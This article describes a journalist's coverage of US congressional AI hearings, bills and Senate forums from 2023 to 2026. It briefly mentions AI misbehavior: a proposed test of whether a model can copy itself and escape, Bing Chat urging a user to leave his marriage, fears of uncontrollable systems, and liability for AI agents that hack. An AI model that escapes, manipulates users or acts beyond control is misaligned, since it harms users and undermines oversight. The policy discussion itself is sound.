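# Gabby Miller's reporting on AI bills and hearings in the US Congress, 2023–2024

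## Miller's work at Tech Policy Press and the May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman

Gabby Miller is a journalist who covers technology policy in the United States Congress. In 2023 and 2024 she was a staff writer at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit website about technology and democracy, and reported on the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) as its members tried to regulate artificial intelligence. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, members of both chambers were holding hearings on AI, introducing bills and inviting company leaders to private meetings. When that Congress ended, the country still had no general federal law on AI.

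Much of what Miller published on AI bills and hearings in Congress consists of hearing transcripts and summaries of witnesses' arguments. She offers few judgements of her own, so it matters whether a claim in her work comes from a senator, a witness or Miller herself.

### From news funding to Capitol Hill

Before reporting on Congress, Miller worked on data projects about press coverage at Media Matters for America, a nonprofit that tracks conservative misinformation. She also had a master's degree from Columbia's journalism school. She next studied newsroom cutbacks during the pandemic at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, according to the center's early profile *Gabby Miller*. CJR's *Tow Center Reports* lists her resulting December 2021 report on more than 6,150 laid-off news workers.

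She went on to lead the center's "platforms and publishers" project, which looked at the money technology companies gave to journalism "to advance their own policy interests," in the words of Tech Policy Press' profile *Gabby Miller*. One example of such work is the Tow Center's tally of Facebook's giving, in *Where did Facebook’s funding for journalism really go*. Facebook had promised $300 million over three years for news programs around the world. The center went through every publicly announced program since 2018 that paid money directly to local newsrooms in the United States, and could trace $29.4 million, shared by 564 organizations. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the promise was global and included more than direct payments.

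Miller joined Tech Policy Press in 2023, the year it hired its first staff. She covered Congress there mainly through hearing transcripts and running trackers. The transcripts were lightly edited and opened with her summary of who testified and what was at issue. Each tracker was a single page that was updated as events unfolded. Her tracker of the AI Insight Forums, the closed meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held from September to December 2023, is dated December 8, 2023. *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023* (Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues, 2023) ranked it second. She also shared the byline on monthly summaries of the field, including *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024), dated August 30.

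Two of the transcripts Miller introduced cover hearings outside the main fight over licensing. Her *Transcript* (2023) of December 15 covers a House subcommittee hearing on December 12 about how the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA, should secure AI. In her summary, Miller notes that Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM called for an inventory of where AI is running, and that the security executive Alex Stamos said a very small group can now do what Russia needed a building full of English speakers to do in 2016.

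Miller's *Transcript* (2024), dated June 6, records a Joint Economic Committee hearing on AI and economic growth. This time her introduction is only two sentences long. One witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes, nearly the opposite of what Altman had proposed to the Senate a year earlier.

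Miller later moved to Politico, where she continued covering AI policy in Congress. Politico Pro's *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026), a June briefing, lists her as Capitol Hill Tech Reporter. That same month she co-wrote *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), a Politico story about a House draft that would override some state AI laws.

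### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee, which may hold hearings on it. If the chair decides to take the bill further, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The full chamber then votes on the bill, though the Senate can instead pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. The other chamber must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A bill that does not complete these steps within a single two-year Congress dies, and its supporters have to reintroduce it under a new number.

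Committee chairs and floor leaders do not have to give any bill a vote, and they have little time to allot. Few bills get through, as Miller (2024) shows in *Kamala Harris’ Views On Tech Policy, As Told By Her Senate Record*, published September 5 during the presidential campaign. The article lists the technology bills and resolutions that Harris introduced or cosponsored as a senator from 2017 to 2021. Tech Policy Press searched congress.gov, the official database, for 21 terms, from "ai" to "telemedicine," and found 53 items, eight of them introduced by Harris. The status of 43 is listed as "Introduced." Three became law under their own numbers, and a fourth, on the treatment of the Uyghurs in China, became law in an amended version with a different number.

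Only two of the 53 appear under the heading of artificial intelligence, and both are versions of the AI in Government Act, which was meant to help federal agencies adopt the technology. Senator Brian Schatz introduced it in September 2018, but it got no further before that Congress ended. He reintroduced it in May 2019, and this time it reached the Senate calendar but never got a floor vote. A bill can stall this way without organized opposition. The list covers only one senator's choices, so it doesn't show how often bills succeed in general.

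A bill can still fail after a committee approves it. In May 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, recalled that the committee had approved seven AI bills the year before and that they "kind of got stuck in the lame duck," the weeks between the November election and the start of a new Congress. She thought this was partly because Ted Cruz, the Republican who by then chaired the committee, had not been ready to negotiate.

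### The hearing of May 16, 2023

The Senate's public argument over AI licensing began on May 16, 2023, when the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Tech Policy Press published Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), by its chief executive and editor, Justin Hendrix, the same day. The transcript was rushed and contains errors, such as "Mr. Almond" for Altman, and Hendrix told readers to check quotations against the video. Miller has no known report on the hearing.

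The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in a software clone of his voice, made from his floor speeches. Blumenthal then said Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and several colleagues from both parties returned to that failure during the morning. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

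Altman asked Congress to regulate AI. He did so most clearly when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. Second, he proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Third, he proposed independent audits, so that outside experts, and not only the company or the agency, would judge whether a model met the standards.

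Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on who would need a license. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave two offhand examples: changing a person's behavior or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

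Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that anyone could design a license for a technology this broad, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-made images would not require a license. Altman agreed, and said the license was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people in all areas, not for what models could do at the time. By his account, the license would have put little or no burden on the products OpenAI was then selling.

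Marcus also wanted an agency, preferably at cabinet level, but one that would review products based on their reach. Before a product goes out to a hundred million people, Marcus told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Such a rule would very probably have covered ChatGPT. Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case showing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. By contrast, Marcus summarized the companies' preferred plan as "trust us." Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and asked for public money for research into making AI trustworthy.

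Montgomery proposed what IBM called precision regulation, which would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, without a new agency or a general license. Congress would define which uses carry high risk and set the strictest rules for those. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, for the riskier uses, publish assessments of bias and other effects. Montgomery cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a law built on the same idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, disagreed, arguing that a commission has to license a nuclear power plant before anyone can build it and that AI should be no different. Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need a license but maintained that existing regulators could oversee AI, and later added that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present harms.

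The two sides disagreed over whether the law should regulate models or their uses. Hirono raised the main difficulty with IBM's answer, which was that the same tool that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud. A rule about uses can punish the person who commits the fraud, but it gives the developer of a general-purpose model little guidance before release. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat who was friendlier to the European approach, objected that existing regulators are short of money and lack many of the legal powers they would need. The hard problem with licensing was the one Ossoff had raised. Altman could name capabilities that should require a license, but nobody at the hearing offered a way to measure them.

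The witnesses said less about liability, the legal responsibility for harm. Graham asked whether someone injured by an AI tool could sue its maker under existing law, and Altman would not say. He agreed only that companies need clear responsibility and that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what others post.

This was all testimony, and the senators had no licensing bill before them. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was the subcommittee's ranking member, promised more hearings and held one on legislation in September 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

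### Altman's return in 2025

Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, before the Commerce Committee, beside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), also for Tech Policy Press, describes a marked shift from two years earlier. Altman now said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. He also said "I don't think we need it" about a much milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards, though he allowed that it could help. He favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

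This nearly reverses Altman's answer to Kennedy. The second of Altman's three proposals had been to require models to pass tests before release. He had also wanted the license for the stronger models still to come, and by 2025 models were much stronger. His opening statement did not explain the change. Politics may account for some of it, since Donald Trump had returned to the White House promising to remove what he saw as barriers to AI, and Cruz had taken over the committee. Business may have contributed too, since by Altman's figures more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, which made any delay to a release more expensive.

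Cruz opened the session by attacking European-style rules and complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing and official guidance in the US. Altman said he had found the chairman's remarks inspiring and put his script aside. He told a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

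## The September 2023 hearing and the dispute over licensing and liability

In May 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were asking witnesses for ideas. On September 8, they announced their own outline for an AI law, which they called a framework, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Their subcommittee questioned three witnesses about it on September 12, and Miller's *Transcript* (2023) of the session appeared the next day.

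In one of her few judgements, Miller wrote in her introduction that the witnesses agreed on much, but that their opening statements made their "vantage points and accompanying interests quite stark." She contrasted Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, with the two company witnesses, Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Miller slightly misstates Smith's three goals. She lists safety, licenses and an independent agency, which were all part of his first goal in the testimony. His second was protecting citizens, and his third was using AI to improve public services. The transcript also has some garbled words, which readers can check against the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

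### What the framework contained

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office begins with a licensing requirement for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. They would have to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. Altman had wanted licenses only for models more powerful than those then on sale, but this requirement would have covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, from the start.

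The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including its effects on jobs, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal told the hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for what the office could do.

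Besides requiring licenses, the framework would let the oversight body act against companies whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Victims could also sue. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. It would also ban certain harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

On national security, the senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and countries with gross human rights abuses. On transparency, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and would give independent researchers the data to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and a public database would list serious incidents. The last part, on consumers and children,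 included a right for people to get human review of important AI decisions about them.

The framework did not specify whether a company would need the license to train a model, sell it or put it to use.

### The witnesses' cases

Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, praised the framework and called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, though not sufficient. He compared it to requiring a driver's license before a person gets on the road. Other agencies would keep their current responsibilities, so the Food and Drug Administration would still approve drugs but would have to learn to assess AI.

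Smith also asked for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply. He meant a way to shut the system off, something like the circuit breaker in a house. The framework uses the term more loosely, to include notices and human review.

Smith was more willing to endorse a future license than to accept a smaller duty that Microsoft could have taken on that day. Hawley asked him to verify the ages of people using Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, and to raise the minimum age, which both men took to be 13. He pointed out that the chatbot had urged a New York Times writer to break up his marriage. Smith said Microsoft had fixed that problem by the next day. He would not commit to a higher age, partly because a chatbot could help an eighth grader with algebra. He said he wasn't asking for trust, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation."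 Hawley answered that there was no such obligation yet.

Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality." He argued that an AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and that the output cannot cause harm unless someone connects it to something harmful. In his view, people stay in control if a person always stands between the model and any grave harm. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. The weak point in Dally's argument is that it relies on companies to keep that person in place, even when letting the system act by itself would be cheaper or faster.

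Dally noted that existing laws already govern many uses of AI. He said that high-risk sectors could have stricter licensing, while less risky uses could have lighter rules. IBM had taken a similar position in May, saying that the law should regulate uses of AI.

Hartzog thought that most AI policy so far consisted of "half measures." Transparency does not make anyone accountable, he said, because people can understand a harmful system and still be harmed by it. Removing bias is not enough either, since a system that works equally well on everyone may just be a better tool for controlling everyone. Ethical principles give companies no reason to give up profit. Audits and certifications are necessary, but companies can treat them as a formality.

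Hartzog wanted the law to cover the design of AI systems, as product liability law covers defective product designs. He also asked for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not bargain away. He wanted some practices banned outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

Mazie Hirono said she was not sure what avoiding half measures would mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything. Hartzog later explained to Blumenthal that a half measure is necessary but not sufficient, and leaves the business model and its financial incentives unchanged. He praised the framework for using many tools. But by his test, the license looks like a half measure, because a company would qualify by running compliance programs and accepting audits. The lawsuits and bans come closer to what he wanted.

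### Who would need a license

Jon Ossoff asked the hardest questions. He pointed out that a bill has to define what it regulates, and asked whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed threshold.

Smith said a model like GPT-4 is relatively easy to regulate because it is expensive to create and only a few exist. He then imagined an academic who builds a small open-source model that does only four things well, but someone could use it to create the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on size or cost would miss it. Smith called this a conundrum and did not offer a threshold. He warned against making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one, and said people who don't need one shouldn't have to apply.

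Dally would base regulation on how a model is used. He said a model that decides on a medical procedure needs strict rules, while one that controls a building's temperature does not. This approach works for a model with one use, but it gives less guidance for a general-purpose model that could do both.

Ossoff also asked who would hold the license. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, and compared it to aviation, where Boeing must have a new plane certified before selling it to United Airlines. Under this plan, the developer of a GPT model would need a license before offering the model to Microsoft, which would not need another just to build it into Office. The developer might also have to tell the authority when a training run begins and ends.

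Finally, Ossoff asked how regulation could work once a dangerous model exists, since a trained model is easy to copy and can be run on an offline device. Dally agreed that most models would fit on a large USB drive, and concluded that governments can regulate deployment but will struggle to regulate creation. Hartzog worried that trying to track every copy would require unprecedented surveillance. None of the three witnesses explained how to regulate a model running offline, though Smith pointed to the rules that make banks identify their customers, which are imperfect but have helped against terrorist financing.

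The companies' interests were clearest on exports. Dally said no country controls a choke point in AI. He argued that if buyers could not get American chips, they would buy others, and programmers would write software for those chips, so the United States would lose its lead. Smith answered that "somebody else will" is not a good enough reason to sell, and supported export rules that cover chips, cloud computing and models together. But he resisted when Hawley pressed him to close Microsoft's research centers in China, even though he said the country brought in only about 1.5 percent of the company's revenue.

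Senator John Kennedy said senators were not close to writing a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose," and he expected baby steps.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

One part of the framework already existed as a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity. The text on Congress.gov, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), shows that Hawley introduced it on June 14, 2023, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. Miller mistakenly wrote that its formal introduction coincided with the September hearing, perhaps because the framework, which was new that month, repeats the bill's main idea.

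Under the bill, Section 230 would not block a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data a person provides. Services would keep their protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

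The bill would not create a new right to sue, so a victim would still have to prove a claim under another law, such as defamation law. But the word "involves" is broad, and a social network that used generative AI to summarize a user's post might lose its protection in a suit over that post. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included the R Street Institute (2023) called the bill sweeping and said it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

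Two days after that letter, dated December 11, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported that Cruz noted no committee had considered the bill. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but wanted to reform it, and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation. Hawley said he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

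Tech Policy Press's entry on the bill describes this as a rejection by the Senate, but the Senate never voted on it. LegiScan's *US SB1993* (2023) lists only one action, the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended.

### The liability debate at the sixth forum

The same question came up between the hearing and Cruz's objection, at the sixth of Schumer's closed forums on November 8, 2023. Reporters could not attend, so Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, relied on participants' written statements and interviews with them.

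Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, so the dispute was over who provides a chatbot's answer. Many participants argued that the AI company does. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project wrote that the most sensible reading of the law treats generative AI as a content creator, but that the ambiguity would persist unless Congress acted. Arnold linked to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

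Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the other side. He compared generative AI to a search engine, since both respond to a user's request with results based on other people's information. The foundation feared that liability would discourage innovation, so it wanted Congress to amend Section 230. The comparison is strongest when a chatbot repeats what it found on a web page, and much weaker when it makes up an accusation that no one had published.

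Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, agreed that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. But Lewis thought existing copyright and civil rights law could handle many cases, and gave more importance to an expert regulator that could keep up with the technology.

Even if Section 230 doesn't bar a lawsuit, a court has to decide which company is liable. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a case in which one company creates the training data, a second develops the model and a third builds the application on top of it. Jain said most participants agreed that liability should fall on the party best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm.

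Suppose a health app tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If the data supplier sold dosage tables full of errors and promised they were accurate, the supplier was probably best placed to prevent the injury. If the tables were correct but the developer knew from testing that its model often invented numbers and told no one, the fault lies mainly with the developer. If the developer had warned customers not to use the model for dosing, the app maker should have followed that warning or had a pharmacist check the answers.

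The result also depends on the standard of liability, which Jain said greatly interested the senators. Under negligence, the patient has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Strict liability makes the patient's case easier because a company can owe damages even if it was careful, but the law still has to specify which of the three is responsible. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill settles neither point. But the framework's testing and incident reports might have helped the patient by giving a court some record of what the developer knew.

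### What became of the framework

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress passed no licensing law that year or the next. While Schumer was still majority leader, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell also planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, which cites Politico.

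In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the closest successor to their original licensing proposal. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers of advanced models would have to take part in a federal evaluation program and could not deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria. This is in effect the kind of deployment license Smith had described to Ossoff.

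The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, relies mainly on audits and disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, and all developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model.

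The FRONTIER Act would license only the outside organizations that assess the largest developers. The Commerce Department could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days if it found in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. So a company could release a model without permission, and the government would have to justify stopping it, whereas a license requires the company to make its case before release.

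A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also calls for the government to review and approve AI products before their release. It would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a law with this and other requirements.

Two Senate bills take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm their systems cause. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give some developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe listed both bills, along with the FRONTIER Act and the data center bill, as introduced, with no further progress.

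In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined several approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The same month, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, described a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules.

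By then Hawley was focusing on liability for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often without the human check that Dally had counted on. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley held a hearing on agents on September 30 and introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to make the agents' developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking. His call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

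## The closed Senate forums on AI and the roadmap that followed

While Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a different way for senators to learn about AI on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In an ordinary hearing, senators take five-minute turns asking questions, and the subject often changes from one turn to the next. Schumer said AI would have turned into something new before Congress could act on what it learned that way. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), he wanted developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months." The committees would still write the bills.

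His co-hosts were Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In their 2024 roadmap, they said they also held the forums because AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction and because the people with a stake in it too rarely talk to one another.

Schumer did not mention in his speech that the meetings would be private. VentureBeat pointed this out when plans for the first forum showed that the press and the public could not attend.

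### The first forum and the complaints about secrecy

The first forum took place on September 13, the day after the hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Each had three minutes to speak, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, based on attendees' accounts, that Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned of existential risks. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licenses that other companies favored, as his colleague Christina Montgomery had in May.

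Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and every guest raised a hand. The question was easy to agree on because it left open what the government should do. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

More than 65 senators came, but they could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, told reporters that she did not understand why the press had been barred, according to Michigan Public (2023). Miller quotes her calling closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. In Fortune (2023), she complained that all the senators were sitting there and asking nothing. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical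 of the industry, put the guests' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

The hosts argued that people would speak more frankly without an audience. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told reporters afterward that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished." Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that the senators asked strong, well-informed questions and that nobody was trying to get a partisan moment on television. He also saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes.

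Capps has a point about television, since senators perform for cameras. But the hosts could have kept the cameras out and published a transcript later, so the public could check what companies had told the Senate.

Meeting in private also did not solve the shortage of time, which had been Schumer's own complaint about hearings. The fourth forum gave 16 guests two hours, or less than eight minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that she didn't have enough time to raise her hand again and talk about discrimination in banking.

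### How Miller reconstructed the forums

Miller first published her tracker on September 21, eight days after the first forum, and last updated it on December 8, two days after the final two forums. She said its purpose was to understand which ideas, people and organizations were influencing lawmakers. For each forum, she listed the guests and the subjects discussed. She interviewed guests, read their written statements, used other outlets' coverage and invited guests to send her material. Pages such as the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* made the written statements public.

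Miller's entry on the first forum has the least detail about what people said, because she had little beyond official statements, remarks to the press and leaks. The later entries quote guests at length. A written statement records only what someone prepared to say, and an interview gives only one person's version of an argument. Miller usually names her sources, so readers can take their interests into account.

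| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests listed by Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
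| 8 | December 6 | Extreme risks | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

These lists add up to 165 attendances. Lazzaro gives the same total, but she also refers readers to the tracker, so her count may not be independent. The official list, in the roadmap's appendix, has 174 entries. The difference of nine comes entirely from the first forum, for which the appendix lists 31 people. Axios (2023) reported that Schumer had asked guests who could not stay for the afternoon to have a senior deputy present. That probably explains the difference, because nine of the 31 came from an organization that already had someone on the list. Nick Clegg, for example, came from Meta with Zuckerberg.

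The number of individuals is a little lower than either total because some speakers attended more than one forum. Miller wrote that only two did, but the appendix lists five people twice, including Schmidt and Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir.

About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies. After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Industry's share had dropped to about 41 percent. Labor unions were best represented at the third forum, with five of the 15 seats.

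The counts are good evidence of whom the hosts chose to hear, and they show that the hosts chose more widely after the first forum. But the tracker's "civil society" category is broad. It covers labor unions, civil rights groups, and think tanks, including both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, so the 40 or so people in it were not a bloc opposing the 44 from industry.

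A seat at a forum is also a poor measure of influence. Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, was one of 16 guests at the fourth forum, but several people in the room told Tech Policy Press that he got a notable amount of the speaking time. Senators' attendance also varied. The first forum, with its many technology executives, drew about two-thirds of the Senate, while Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth.

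Miller seldom gives her own opinion in the tracker. She calls the fourth forum "somewhat balanced" and Ton-That an "eyebrow-raising guest." She was not surprised that guests at the second forum clashed over regulation, because one of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, had just published a manifesto that "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder."

### The eighth forum and p(doom)

The eighth forum, on the morning of December 6, covered extreme risks. The guests included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the investor Martin Casado. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability that artificial general intelligence ends in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)," the optimistic counterpart.

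Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, gave a p(doom) somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller that he doesn't think much about the exact figure, and that he would find the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent) unacceptably high.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem." The danger from AI, unlike the weather, depends on what companies and governments decide to do about it.

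Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did not give a number either. She put doom from artificial general intelligence in about the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. The comparison is useful but supports her side less than it seems to, because physicists could show that accelerators are safe by pointing to well-tested theory and to cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions naturally. Russell complained that nobody at the forum claimed to know how to control such AI, while many said there was no risk.

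He also told Miller that a number of guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they matched "almost perfectly" the people with a financial interest in the matter. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

Miller did not publish the individual answers, so Russell's account is the only source for the pattern. If the pattern was real, money may have shaped the guests' beliefs, as Russell thought, but people who see no danger are also more likely to work for AI companies or invest in them. Participants also discussed the opposite suspicion, that companies like OpenAI play up the danger to win rules that would keep out competitors. Attendees told Tech Policy Press that the group quickly dismissed this idea.

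Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, said attendees argued less over whether artificial general intelligence is possible than over whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. Fidutam was concerned that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers. Bell said many guests thought dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones.

That is plausible where one safeguard serves both purposes, as a rule requiring tests before release might. It applies less to Bourgon's main worry about systems that act in ways their designers never intended, because checking a hiring program for racial bias reveals little about whether people could control a far more capable system.

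### The ninth forum

Miller called that afternoon's session on national security "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine. Among its 21 guests she counted two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union, which represents engineers and other technical workers. In November she had also counted think tanks as civil society. Eleven of the 21 guests came from companies, investors or a trade group, a smaller share than at the first forum. But the first forum had more guests from unions and civil rights groups, so the guest lists support her judgement better if she meant that there were too few critics than if she meant that there were too many executives.

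Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then asked Schmidt the first few questions. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, told Miller he had pushed back when they urged "big bets on AI" and had called for strict oversight of the spending. In their written statements, the two civil liberties groups objected that defense and intelligence agencies were exempt from many safeguards that apply elsewhere in government.

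In the roadmap, the senators wrote that participants in the session agreed on the need for robust investment. Their summary mentions no disagreement and leaves out both Biggs's objection and the exemptions.

### What the roadmap recommended

The four hosts published their 31-page roadmap, organized by subject into eight chapters, on May 15, 2024. The same day, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) regrouped the roadmap's recommendations into funding, new legislation and areas for further study.

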